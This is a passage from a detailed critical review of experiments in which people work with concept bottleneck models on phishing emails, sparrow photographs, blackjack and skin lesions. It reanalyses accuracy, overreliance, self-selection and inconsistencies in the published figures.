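The support did not change how confident people were in their answers (p = .588). On a scale from 0 (a guess) to 6 (extreme confidence), participants gave the top rating to 25% of their answers and the bottom rating to 3%. Unaided people gave the top rating about as often as the others, although they misclassified almost a quarter of the emails. Bogani and colleagues argue that people who already feel sure have less reason to rely on an explanation. This would help explain the small effect of the concepts, but the experiment did not test the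 idea because it did not vary how familiar the task was.

The supported groups also rated their agreement with eight statements about the system on a seven-point scale. Neither average trust (p = .187) nor the ratings of any single statement differed between the groups. When the researchers excluded the 31 people who had never changed a concept, the groups differed on only one statement, that the system outperforms a human novice. The median rating was 3.5 with editable concepts and 4 with only the label (p = .007). The researchers suggest that working with the concepts may have lowered trust in the system's abilities. The evidence is thin because only one of the eight statements showed a difference, and people who chose to use the controls may have been more sceptical from the start.

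### Against the AI alone

The model was right on 80% of the experiment's items. The three supported groups were right on 81% to 83%, slightly more than both the model and the unaided group. This meets the definition of complementarity, but the margins are small, and the researchers tested the groups against one another rather than against the model.

The result also depends on the choice of 80% accuracy. On the full test set, the model was right 92.3% of the time. The researchers had a sensible reason for including extra errors, since they wanted to see how people respond to them. But the extra errors made wrong advice 2.6 times as common as it would be in a random sample of these emails.

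The formula for team accuracy shows how much this matters. People with fixed concepts were right on 83% of all items and 68% of those with wrong advice, so they must have been right on about 86.8% of those with right advice. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 92.3% of the time, then

team accuracy = 0.923 × 0.868 + 0.077 × 0.68 = 0.85

| | Right when the advice is right | Right when the advice is wrong | Overall, model 80% accurate | Overall, model 92.3% accurate |
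|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 87.5% | 55% | 81% | 85% |
| Fixed concepts | 86.8% | 68% | 83% | 85% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 80% | 92.3% |

Both groups would score about seven points below the model alone. The advantage of fixed concepts over labels would almost disappear, because it came from the emails with wrong advice, which would be much rarer. Assuming people behaved the same way, those with fixed concepts would beat the model only if its accuracy were below about 84%.

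People might reject correct advice less often on an ordinary mix of emails, however, because Bogani and colleagues chose theirs partly for their difficulty. In a pilot study, 134 people classified emails from the test set without help, and about half of the emails in the main experiment were ones that at least one of them had got wrong. To match the model's accuracy, though, people would need to be right on about 94% of the emails where it was right, if they still caught 68% of its errors. The model's real accuracy may also be above 92.3%, because the researchers excluded some misclassified emails that they suspected the dataset had labelled wrongly.

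Removing the sender's address could also matter, since participants had little to go on except text that the model had also processed. In an ordinary inbox, people can look at the address, check where a link leads, and remember whether they have an account with the company. This extra information would probably raise unaided accuracy, and it could help people catch errors that correcting concepts would not reveal.

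Even with such information, people can do worse than their AI. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own phishing agent with 167 professional security analysts. The agent, which is not a CBM, gives a verdict and a short written reason. The analysts could inspect each email's full source, a list of its links and screenshots of the linked pages. The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the trial, so Bono planted two errors in each queue of 25 by reversing the verdict and supplying a plausible false reason. This left the agent right on 92% of the emails, close to the CBM's natural accuracy.

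Analysts who saw the verdicts agreed with 88% of the correct "malicious" verdicts and 86% of the correct "not malicious" ones. They caught 46% of the false alarms and 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. Weighting these rates by how often each case occurred gives an overall accuracy of about 83%, compared with 68% for analysts without the agent and 92% for the agent alone. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so accuracy was not their only aim. But the agent alone would also have scored more points than they did, 35 to 33.

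Bono also found that overreliance depended on the type of error. Analysts with the agent missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, while analysts without it missed 17% of the same emails. When the agent raised a false alarm, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes. Bogani and colleagues found no sign of a similar difference between phishing and legitimate emails, but they used only three misclassified emails of each type and could easily have missed a difference.

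## The sparrow experiment: a gain for people who used the controls

In the second experiment by Bogani and colleagues, 342 people decided whether birds in photographs were Savannah sparrows or Le Conte's sparrows. People who saw the model's concepts were more accurate than people who worked alone. Compared with people who saw only the model's answer, they were clearly more accurate only after the researchers excluded everyone who had never changed a concept. The claim that a CBM can improve accuracy more than label-only advice depends on the comparison that leaves those people out.

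### The birds and the model

The design matched the email experiment, with the same four groups and ten items per person, two of them with wrong advice. Few participants would know either species, so everyone first saw three example photographs of each. The ten test photographs came from a pool of 20, four of which the model got wrong. The researchers used only photographs that showed every relevant part of the bird, and they checked the concept labels by eye.

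The concept encoder had never seen either species. It learned the six concepts from 4,745 photographs of other birds, and it detected several of them badly in the 59 test photographs of the two sparrows:

| Concept shown to participants | Label in the dataset | Points to | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | Striped breast | Savannah | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| White throat | White throat | Savannah | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
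| Crested head | Brown crown | Savannah | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Warm-coloured chest | Buff breast | Le Conte's | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | Buff nape | Le Conte's | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Plain sides | Solid belly | Le Conte's | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

These rates imply that about 136 of the 354 concept values, or 38%, disagreed with the dataset. For example, the encoder flagged a striped chest on about 54 of the 59 birds, when only 30 had one. Renaming also changed the meaning of two concepts. For one, the encoder had learned to detect a brown crown, while participants looked for a crest, a tuft of feathers. For the other, it had learned about the nape, at the back of the neck, while participants looked at the eyebrow.

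The model still named the right species 81.4% of the time, because the six concepts back one another up. The dataset gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, and the researchers chose only concepts on which the two species differ. In the training data, every Savannah sparrow therefore has all three Savannah concepts and none of the others, and every Le Conte's sparrow has the reverse. No concept is a better guide than any other, and the training method, which penalises large weights, should give all six the same weight. The model in effect adds up six votes:

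total = stripes + throat + crest − eyebrow − warm chest − plain sides

Each value lies between −1 and +1, and a positive total means a Savannah sparrow. The total will often have the correct sign even if a couple of concepts are wrong. If all six concepts are right, the answer must be right, and the researchers confirmed that the label predictor scored 100% on the test photographs when they gave it the true concepts. So a wrong answer always comes with at least one concept on the screen that is wrong according to the dataset's labels. One click may be enough to correct the answer, since a click moves the total by between 1 and 2.

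Correcting concepts could help much more here than in the email task, where perfect concepts would have raised the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Accuracy

People named 73% of the birds correctly without help, 79% with label-only advice, 82% with fixed concepts and 83% with editable concepts. The gain over the unaided group was significant for fixed concepts (p = .016) and editable concepts (p = .005), but not for label-only advice (p = .512).

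These results don't show that concepts helped more than the label alone, because neither concept group differed significantly from the label-only group (p = 1 for fixed, p = .637 for editable). The label multiplied the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 1.42 with sparrows, about the same as the 1.44 with emails. Only the email result was significant, because its estimate was more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.89, compared with 0.95 to 2.11 for sparrows.

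By a rough calculation, editable concepts could be anywhere from one point worse than labels to nine points better. Editable and fixed concepts differed by one point (p = 1).

The model was right on 80% of the items, so both concept groups were more accurate than the model alone, while the label-only group was less accurate. The margins are again small, and the researchers did not test them. But 80% is close to the model's normal accuracy on these birds, so the comparison with the model alone is fairer than it was for the emails, where the model would normally have been right 92.3% of the time.

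### Leaving out the people who never clicked

Of the 86 people who could edit concepts, 30 (35%) never did. Without those 30 people, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = .049).

The result is only just statistically significant. The raw p-value was about .008, which the researchers multiplied by six because they compared six pairs of groups. They had already made the same six comparisons with everyone included. Multiplying by 12 to account for both sets would give a p-value of about .10, though that would be too strict because the two sets share most of their data. The researchers also didn't include the exclusion in the list of analyses in their methods.

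The bigger problem is self-selection. People who click on the boxes may be more careful or motivated than people who don't, and might have scored higher with any kind of support. The label-only group presumably included careless people too, but it had no boxes to click, so the researchers could not identify and exclude them.

The published figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the whole group scored 83% and the 56 people who clicked scored 86%, the 30 who never clicked must have scored about 77%. Suppose this nine-point gap has nothing to do with the controls and exists in every group. The label-only group's 79% would then combine about 82% for people inclined to click and 73% for the rest. Among people inclined to click, editable concepts would be ahead by 86% to 82%. The full groups also differed by four points, and that difference was not significant.

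Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the objection but think self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion did not improve accuracy comparably in the email experiment. Their own tables weaken this reply. Leaving out the people who never clicked raised the estimated odds advantage of editable concepts over labels from 1.15 to 1.41 for emails, a little over a fifth, and from 1.39 to 1.89 for sparrows, a little over a third. The email advantage was still not statistically significant. But since changing concepts brought no visible benefit with emails, the advantage there most likely rose because the people who remained were more careful.

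Self-selection could also be stronger in the sparrow experiment. Far more recruits failed the attention checks than in the email experiment, so the people who passed may have differed more in how hard they tried.

Comparing the full fixed and editable groups gives an estimate of the effect of clicking without excluding anyone. The two groups saw the same information and differed only in the controls. If the controls made no difference to people who left them alone, the whole one-point difference between the groups came from the 65% who used them, and their average benefit was about 1 / 0.65 = 1.5 points. This estimate is very uncertain, but it gives no sign of a large effect. Even after the exclusion, people with editable concepts were not significantly more accurate than people with fixed ones (p = .710).

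A separate test on bird photographs also found little difference. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, studied a classifier that is not a CBM but compares patches of a photograph with patches of known birds. In one version, users could choose which patches it compared and see how its answer changed. Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original answer, which was right about half the time. Their decisions were correct 73.6% of the time with the controls and 72.7% without them. Eighteen people were too few to reveal a modest benefit, but they understood the technology and used the controls about twice per photograph on average.

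### Where the gain came from

The formula for team accuracy shows which items produced the gain. Bogani and colleagues report how often each group was right when the advice was right. Since exactly 80% of the items had right advice, the score on the remaining items follows from the overall accuracy. For the label-only group,

h0 = (0.79 − 0.8 × 0.85) / 0.2 = 0.55

Rounding in the published figures could shift each derived score by four or five points. The researchers report two of the scores directly, 60% for the whole editable-concepts group and 65% for the people who clicked. The formula gives 59% and 66%, each one point off, so it is accurate enough to use here.

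| | Overall | Right when the advice is right | Right when the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Fixed concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |
| Editable concepts, only people who clicked | 86% | 91% | 65% |
| AI alone | 80% | 100% | 0% |

All the benefit over working alone came from items where the advice was right. Fixed concepts raised accuracy on those items by 16 points, which adds about 13 points to the overall score. On items where the advice was wrong, people with fixed concepts did about 19 points worse than unaided people, which lowers the overall score by about 4 points. Accuracy on these items was lower than unaided people's in all three conditions, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction (p = .058 for fixed concepts, p = .101 for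 labels, p = .919 for editable concepts).

This conflicts with the most encouraging result of the email experiment, where people with fixed concepts resisted wrong advice better than people with only the label, by 68% to 55%. With the sparrows, fixed concepts did not help people resist wrong advice, and the regression estimate of the difference between the two groups on these items is close to zero. The effect should have been easier to find with the sparrows, because people could see from the bird that the concepts were wrong. Either the email result was partly luck, or the effect depends on something about the task that nobody has identified.

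The regression also suggests that the harm came mostly from one of the two species. On the misclassified birds of that species, it estimates that a typical person would be correct 84% of the time without support and 57% to 61% of the time with support, depending on the kind. For the other species, the estimates are 61% without support, 52% with labels, 53% with fixed concepts and 65% with editable concepts. The experiment had only two misclassified photographs of each species, so the pattern may reflect two particular birds.

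Accuracy rose from 83% to 86% when the researchers left out the people who never clicked. They attribute the rise mainly to better resistance to the model's errors. Accuracy improved more when the advice was wrong, from 60% to 65%, than when it was right, from 89% to 91%. But participants saw four times as many items with right advice, so those items contributed about 1.6 points to the rise and the wrong-advice items about 1.0, though rounding makes the exact split uncertain.

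The comparison with the label-only group is clearer. People who clicked beat that group by seven points, about five of which came from accepting correct advice more often. In the researchers' supplementary analysis, the two groups differed significantly when the advice was correct (p = .031) but not when it was wrong (p = 1). The pattern was similar for the law school questions used by Cohen and colleagues.

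### A lesson that only the concept groups received

As in the email experiment, only the concept groups read the list of concepts. This is a bigger problem for the comparison with labels here, because such a list may add little in a familiar task, but it taught people who had never heard of a Le Conte's sparrow how to recognise one. They learned that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow and a warm-coloured chest a Le Conte's, and a picture for each concept showed them where to look. The label-only group had to work out the differences from the three example photographs of each species.

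Someone who had read the list could have done the task without any AI. Suppose a person judges each of the six features correctly 80% of the time, picks the species that more features point to, and guesses when there is a tie. If the mistakes are independent, this person would name 94% of the birds correctly. With 90% accuracy on each feature, the figure would be 99%.

Advice on where to look can help people identify birds. In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), people who had failed to match a photograph to another bird of the same kind saw which parts of the bird an AI had identified as most informative, then tried again. Seeing those parts helped them correct their mistakes.

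We can only infer from the published instructions that the list caused some of the gain. The results on the wrong-advice items are weak evidence against it. Knowing the features should help most when the model is wrong, yet people with fixed concepts were right on only about half of those items. Perhaps most people made little use of the list once the task began. Or they may have used it but given more weight to the model's wrong boxes than to what they saw on the bird.

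### The people who failed the attention checks

The researchers recruited 551 people for this experiment and excluded 209 of them, or 38%, compared with 9% in the email experiment. Most of the exclusions (196) were for failing an attention check, and 130 of those 196 people were in the no-support group. Adding the failures to the final group sizes gives approximate failure rates:

| | Failed an attention check | In the final sample | Approximate failure rate |
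|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 130 | 85 | 60% |
| Label only | 38 | 85 | 31% |
| Fixed concepts | 19 | 86 | 18% |
| Editable concepts | 9 | 86 | 9% |

The checks were instructions embedded in the on-screen text. Bogani and colleagues suggest that people without support overlooked the instructions because they were not used to finding text there. If so, failing a check has little to do with how well someone would have classified birds, and the exclusions did little to bias the comparison. But if the checks mostly removed careless people, they removed many more of them from the unaided group than from the others. The remaining unaided people would then be unusually attentive, and the experiment would underestimate the benefit of support.

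Bogani and colleagues could use the same reasoning to partly answer the self-selection problem, but they do not. The attention checks had already removed almost a third of recruits from the label-only group and about a tenth from the editable-concepts group. Leaving out the people who never clicked may have removed some of the kind of careless people the checks had caught in the label-only group. The two filters are too different to tell how far their effects cancel out.

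The high failure rate also affected how the researchers assigned people to groups. They assigned the first 400 recruits at random. Continuing that way would have been expensive and left the groups very unequal in size, so they placed the last 151 in whichever groups were short of people. Later recruits could differ from earlier ones, and most of them would have gone to the no-support group. The researchers report that using only the first 400 did not change the results, but they give no figures. At the failure rates above, that smaller sample would have included roughly 40 people in the no-support group.

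### What people corrected, and why accuracy stopped at 86%

People used the controls better with the photographs than with the emails. They changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right, compared with 22% and 9% for the emails. They made an average of 9.62 changes over the ten photographs. Together, these figures suggest that about four in five changes were to wrong concepts, whereas fewer than half were for the emails. This supports the idea that people correct visible features more reliably than tone.

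Accuracy was 88% on photographs where people changed at least one concept and 79% where they changed none (p < .001). This difference doesn't directly measure the benefit of correcting, because people chose when to click. Of the trials without a change, 300 came from the 30 people who never clicked, so the comparison is partly between different people. Leaving those people out did not shrink the difference, which suggests that it also exists within individuals. But a person may click more on photographs where the features are easy to see, and those birds may also be the easiest to name. Some people will have clicked after making up their minds, because the instructions asked them to correct concepts they disagreed with even when they agreed with the answer. An experiment could settle whether correcting improves accuracy by locking the controls on a random half of each person's photographs.

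With true concepts, the model would have been right every time, but the people who used the controls were right 86% of the time. One reason is that they left many errors in place. If the 30 people who never clicked made none of the changes, the others changed about half of the wrong concepts they saw, whereas Koh and colleagues' simulated user changed every wrong concept. Pugnana and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that people can tell when a correction is needed and always make the right one. In this experiment, people clearly could not always tell when a correction was needed.

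Missed corrections explain only about half of the shortfall. People who clicked were wrong on 9% of the items with right advice and 35% of those with wrong advice. Because right advice was more common, each kind of item accounts for about seven of the 14 missing points. When the model had named the bird correctly, some people may have changed a concept that was right and so switched the answer to the wrong species. Others may have disagreed with the model. Better detection of the model's errors would not have prevented these mistakes.

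### When a wrong concept casts doubt on a right answer

People might reject a right answer because the concepts beside it look wrong. Bogani and colleagues explored this using only the trials where the model had named the right species. They checked the concepts for each photograph against their own hand-made labels and counted how many were wrong.

For people with fixed concepts, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 0.72. One error would reduce accuracy from 90% to about 87%, and two would reduce it to about 82%. For people with editable concepts, the estimate was 1.21 (the main discussion of the result gives 1.12), so errors did no apparent harm. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = .042).

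The evidence is weak. Neither estimate differed significantly from no effect (p = .415 for fixed concepts, p = .624 for editable ones), although the two estimates differed significantly from each other. The analysis was exploratory and was not corrected for the other tests in the study. It also covers only 16 photographs, none with more than two wrong concepts, so anything else that made some of those birds confusing could have affected the result.

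Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, tested the effect of wrong explanations more directly. They asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. Some explanations were wrong even though the answer was right. One kind of explanation was a sentence about visible features, such as a grey head, and so was close to a list of concepts. Less expert participants switched from their own wrong answer to the AI's right one only 3 percentage points less often when the sentence was wrong than when it was correct. When the explanation was a set of photographs of similar birds, wrong examples lowered the rate by 26 points. The researchers suggest that a mismatch between pictures is easier to notice. By that reasoning, a wrong concept should matter most when the user can see at a glance that it is wrong, as with a striped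 chest.

Editable concepts might reduce the harm because they let users find out whether an error matters. Someone who corrects a wrong concept and sees the same species again has reason to keep trusting the answer. Consistent with this, Nguyen and colleagues found that when the system's original answer was right, users accepted it 91% of the time if it stayed the same after they redirected the system, and 75% of the time if it changed. But users also rejected fewer of the wrong answers that stayed the same (53%, compared with 62% to 65% of those that changed), so testing an answer this way can make people more willing to accept it whether or not it is right.

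### Confidence and trust

People were less confident than they had been with emails. They gave the top confidence rating to 12% of their answers and the bottom rating to 7%, compared with 25% and 3% for the emails. Editable concepts raised median confidence to 4 out of 6, compared with 3 for unaided people (p = .025). No other pair of groups differed significantly.

Average trust in the system did not differ significantly between the supported groups (p = .076). As with emails, people who had used the controls were more accurate than the label-only group but agreed less that the system outperforms a human novice (median rating 4 versus 5, p = .005).

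### Three proposed conditions for a gain

Bogani and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that a CBM is more likely to improve decisions when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to understand, and when people are willing to use the controls.

The first two conditions are plausible, but the two experiments cannot separate their effects. The sparrow task was less familiar than the email task and its concepts were clearer, so either difference could have produced the better result. Correcting all the concepts would also have fixed all of the model's mistakes about sparrows but very few of its mistakes about emails. That alone might explain why using the controls was associated with higher accuracy in only one experiment. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary these factors one at a time, for example by giving birdwatchers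 and beginners the same photographs.

It is also unclear how different the two results are. With everyone included, fixed and editable concepts each beat labels by two points for emails, and by three and four points respectively for sparrows. None of these differences was significant, and the researchers did not test whether the advantage was larger for sparrows.

The third condition depends on the comparison that left out the people who never clicked, so it has the same self-selection problem. The experiment does not show that pushing users to correct more concepts would help, because those people might gain nothing from correcting them.

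Both tasks had only two possible answers and six concepts. Bogani and colleagues expect that with more possible answers, people would be less sure and so have more to gain, but would also have more concepts to read and check. The sparrow model was unusually easy to correct because its six concepts all carried the same information. With many species, a user would have to find the few concepts that separate the likely candidates, and a single click would correct the model less often.

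## Blackjack players and dermatologists: the first studies of people correcting concepts

About a year before the email and sparrow experiments appeared, Furby and colleagues published two smaller studies in which people could correct a CBM's concepts, one with blackjack players and one with dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions. Blackjack players who saw concepts chose better moves than players who saw only the model's suggestion, though the evidence is weak. Neither study found a significant gain from changing the concepts. The researchers think this is because people and models use concepts differently.

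### The blackjack study

In blackjack, a player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The researchers recruited 104 people, mostly university students and staff, and each played 15 games. At every turn, players saw their own cards and the dealer's first card. They could hit (take another card), stand (take no more cards) or surrender (give up the hand for a smaller loss). Winning depends partly on luck, so the researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide.

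The model's input was a picture of the cards. Its concepts were the total of the player's cards, whether the player held an ace worth 11, the dealer's first card, and whether the dealer had more than one card. The guide's advice depends on little else, so correct concepts should nearly always produce the correct move. Anyone who can add up cards can check the concepts. Blackjack is therefore a favourable test for corrections, as the sparrow task was.

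Half of the players had an accurate model, which chose the right move for 98.9% of test hands. The other half had a deliberately degraded one. The researchers had trained it on a deck whose aces and sevens looked different, so it often misread those cards in the study's ordinary deck, and it was right for only 81.3% of test hands. Each half had four groups of 13 people:

- Label-only advice showed just the suggested move.
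- Fixed concepts showed the move and three of the concepts.
- Editable concepts showed the move and all of the concepts, each with a slider running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Moving a slider updated the suggested move.
- The last group had editable concepts and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that counted for or against each concept.

Furby and colleagues report the accuracy of the editable groups separately for people who used the sliders and people who never did:

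| | Accurate model | Degraded model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, never used the sliders | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, used the sliders | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, never used the sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, used the sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Fixed concepts beat label-only advice by 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 points with the degraded one. The researchers pooled the results from both models and got a p-value of .042 using a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would double it to about .08. They also ran ten such tests across the two studies without correcting for multiple comparisons. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the true benefit of showing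 concepts could be anywhere from nothing to about ten points.

The accurate model was almost never wrong, so any gain with it must have come almost entirely from players accepting good advice more often. Every group with that model still scored well below the 98.9% it achieved alone on test hands. Some players had their own way of playing, and one commented that the model "did not fit into my existing strategies for the game".

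People did not consistently score higher with sliders than with fixed concepts. With the accurate model, the people with sliders, taken together, scored lower on average than those with fixed concepts. Furby (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* describes the studies more fully, suggests that editing an accurate model misled people. But the fixed-concepts group also saw only three concepts, while the editable groups saw all of them, and the longer list could have distracted people even if they never touched a slider. With only 13 people per group, two groups would have to differ by about seven points to reach significance on a two-tailed test, so most of the differences in the table could easily be chance.

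The study provides little evidence on whether the AI helped. Players made the right move 74.4% of the time with the AI switched off, compared with 83.6% overall with it on. But the AI was off only in the first game, when people were still getting used to the task, so practice alone might explain the improvement. A group that worked without support would have settled the question, and Bogani and colleagues criticise the study for not having one.

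### Errors in the published figures

Several of the published blackjack figures contradict one another, and the thesis has the same errors. The models got 99.8% and 96.4% of concepts right, but the text gives these figures as the models' accuracy. Their suggested moves were right 98.9% and 81.3% of the time. The mistake makes players seem far too sceptical of the degraded model. They agreed with it on 74.6% of moves, which is about 7 points below its real accuracy rather than 22.

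The accuracy table lists 83.3% for people who used the sliders and 84.7% for people who did not. The first figure cannot be right, because all four groups of slider users scored higher. Swapping the two labels fixes this and reproduces the overall average of 83.6%, so people who used the sliders were probably slightly more accurate than the rest. The difference was not significant (p = .27), and neither was the difference between slider users and people who had sliders but did not use them (p = .195).

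Two rows that should cover everyone who used each model repeat the label-only results instead. Their standard errors are about what one would expect for 13 people, so the figures probably do belong to the label-only groups, and the comparison with fixed concepts still holds. The other results imply an average accuracy of about 86% for everyone with the accurate model and 81% with the degraded one. According to the text, the label-only and fixed-concepts groups were the least accurate with the degraded model, but people who had sliders and ignored them scored lower than either group, at 75.7%.

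Two other inconsistencies are harder to resolve. Furby reports accuracy by players' self-rated skill. Every skill group scored at least 89.2% with the accurate model and at least 80.5% with the degraded one. Half of the players had each model, so the overall average should be at least about 85%, but the reported figure is 83.6%.

The figures behind the main result also seem inconsistent. If a model is right 98.9% of the time, its users can be right at most about one percentage point more often than they agree with it. But players with the accurate model and fixed concepts agreed with it on 84.5% of moves and were right on 91.0%. The researchers averaged agreement over moves and accuracy over people, which may account for some of the gap. Agreement was 79.8% in the label-only group, so fixed concepts still had an advantage on this measure, of 4.7 points, but the size of the effect is less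 certain than the accuracy table suggests.

### Who moved the sliders

Of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders, 23 (44%) used them. They made 243 changes over an estimated 60 hands, or fewer than three hands each in 14 games. In the later email and sparrow experiments, about 65% of the people with editable concepts made at least one change.

Slider users edited so few hands that their accuracy depends mostly on the hands they did not edit. The 8.6-point gap between users and non-users with the degraded model (84.3% against 75.7%) therefore mainly reflects differences between the people in the two groups. Those who tried the sliders may already have been more attentive players.

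Furby and colleagues counted a change as corrective if the person moved a concept only once for that hand and set it close to 0 or 1. They counted all other changes as exploratory, meaning that the person was unsure or wanted to see how the suggestion would change. With the accurate model, which had almost nothing to correct, 11 of 84 changes were corrective, compared with 72 of 159 with the degraded model.

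The pattern makes sense, but the sliders make the distinction less clear. A player who overshoots and adjusts the slider again would count as exploring. Bogani and colleagues object that the concepts were yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's card was worth ten, so a setting of 0.6 has no clear meaning. Correcting a misread total could also take two changes, turning off the wrong total and turning on the right one. After the first change, the model's input would be a hand with no total or with two.

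Players made fewer changes as the games went on, but they kept making about two per hand when the degraded model had misread a concept. This suggests they learned to leave correct concepts alone, though the researchers accept that some of the overall decline may be due to the novelty wearing off.

Written comments suggest that people with sliders also understood the degraded model better. Seven of the 13 people with sliders partly identified what was wrong with it, as did five of the 13 who also had saliency maps, compared with two people in each of the other groups. Here too, seeing the full list of concepts may have mattered more than being able to change them.

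### The dermatology study

The second study involved 12 doctors, consultants and trainees in Wales with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten photographs and decided whether the lesion was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The model offered a diagnosis based on 22 concepts, such as "ulcer", "scale" and "black". It was right on seven of the ten.

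All of the clinicians saw the model's diagnosis and concepts and could change the concepts with sliders. Six of them also saw saliency maps. That group was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the six without maps (one-tailed p = .09), a difference of four diagnoses (49 correct out of 60 against 45). The difference did not come from better corrections, since the group with maps made only 11 of the 93 changes, all exploratory.

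The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model. They recognised 88.3% of the melanomas and 68.3% of the keratoses. These results don't show that the AI helped, because no group worked without it, and the specialists might have scored as well or better on these photographs unaided. Bogani and colleagues add that the study had no label-only or fixed-concepts group, so it could not separate the effects of the diagnosis, the concepts and the sliders.

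The clinicians' reports suggest that much of the accuracy came from their own judgment. They mostly said the AI had not influenced them on the first photographs, and their answers changed only slightly for later ones. One wrote that they "didn't use the concepts at all", and a third of the group questioned what the concepts meant or whether they were useful.

The published figures do allow a rough estimate of how the clinicians handled right and wrong advice. With two possible diagnoses, agreeing with the model is correct when it is right and incorrect when it is wrong. In the notation of the team accuracy formula,

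accuracy = q·h1 + (1 − q)·h0

agreement = q·h1 + (1 − q)·(1 − h0)

Adding the two lines removes h0:

accuracy + agreement = 2·q·h1 + (1 − q)

The clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis 77.5% of the time. So 0.783 + 0.775 = 1.4 × h1 + 0.3, which gives h1 = 0.90 and h0 = 0.51. This means they were right on about 90% of the photographs that the model diagnosed correctly (h1) and about half of those it got wrong (h0).

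The team's lead over the model also depends on which photographs were used. The model was right 88.5% of the time on its full test set. If the clinicians had behaved the same way with a model that accurate, they would have scored about 86%, slightly below the model. But the comparison is only approximate, because the full test set covers many other skin conditions.

Seven of the 12 clinicians changed at least one concept. They scored 78.6%, and the other five scored 78.0% (p = .46).

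### More accurate concepts, but no better answers

Furby and colleagues also compared the model's concepts and answers before and after people edited the concepts, much as Koh and colleagues had done with simulated corrections. Their main conclusion is that people often made the concepts more accurate without making the answers more accurate.

The three models gave different results, and only one clearly fits this conclusion:

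- In the dermatology study, the concepts were generally as accurate as before or more so, but the diagnoses did not improve. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis.
- With the degraded blackjack model, up to four changes per hand improved the concepts, and the suggested moves improved or stayed as accurate as before. This is what the simulations would predict.
- The accurate blackjack model had suggested the right move on every hand that people chose to edit. Changes could only do harm, and they made both the concepts and the moves somewhat less accurate.

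The evidence for the conclusion therefore comes mostly from 32 photographs that seven clinicians edited. The researchers suggest that people correct the concepts they consider important, while the model's answer depends on other concepts. This idea is still important because it describes how corrections can fail even when people make them well.

An example with invented weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the model scores a lesion from three concepts, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and answers "melanoma" when the score is above zero:

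score = 2 × black + 0.5 × ulcer − 1 × scale − 0.8

The model has missed both features of a black, ulcerated melanoma, so the score is −0.8 and the answer is "keratosis". A clinician who considers ulcers the most telling sign corrects that concept first. The concepts are now more accurate, but the score rises only to −0.3 and the answer is still wrong, because the model gives that concept little weight, as with the white throat in the sparrow example.

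Even without leakage, an accurate correction can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a keratosis is black and scaly, but the model has detected only the scale. The score is −1.8, and the model correctly answers "keratosis". The clinician, who knows that a keratosis can be black, marks the lesion as black. The score becomes 2 − 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the model switches to "melanoma". The answer is now wrong even though every concept is correct, because the model treats blackness as much stronger evidence of cancer than the clinician does.

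The dermatology model could be expected to weigh concepts differently from its users because it was trained for a broader task. Furby explains that it had learned to separate malignant from benign conditions in general. The researchers relabelled its two outputs as melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis for the study. A feature that helps distinguish cancers from rashes, for example, may be of little use for telling these two lesions apart.

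The study did not measure how much weight the clinicians gave to each concept, so the mismatch remains a hypothesis. The sliders may also explain the result, because about half of the clinicians' changes were exploratory, and some left a concept at an intermediate value that may not have been enough to alter the diagnosis. Collins and colleagues had already found that CBMs trained on definite labels perform poorly when given uncertain corrections.

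The researchers also cite *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which collected 900 sets of concepts that people had picked as relevant to photographs of birds. People differed widely in how many concepts they chose, and tended to favour ones that carried less information about the species. A model could reach its best accuracy with just six of the 28 groups of concepts (wing colour is one group) if an algorithm picked the most informative ones. This supports the idea that people left to themselves will often check the wrong concepts. But it is only indirect evidence about what happened with the skin lesions, because the participants weren't correcting a model's mistakes.

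In blackjack, some of the mismatch between players and the model was about which move to make given the same concepts. A player and the model can agree that the cards add up to 16 and the dealer has a ten but disagree about whether to take another card, and changing the concepts would not settle that disagreement.

### Agreement as a measure of trust

Furby and colleagues treated agreement with the model as a sign of trust. They report that editing increased agreement, sometimes to the point of overreliance. Agreement is especially hard to interpret when people can change the model's answer.

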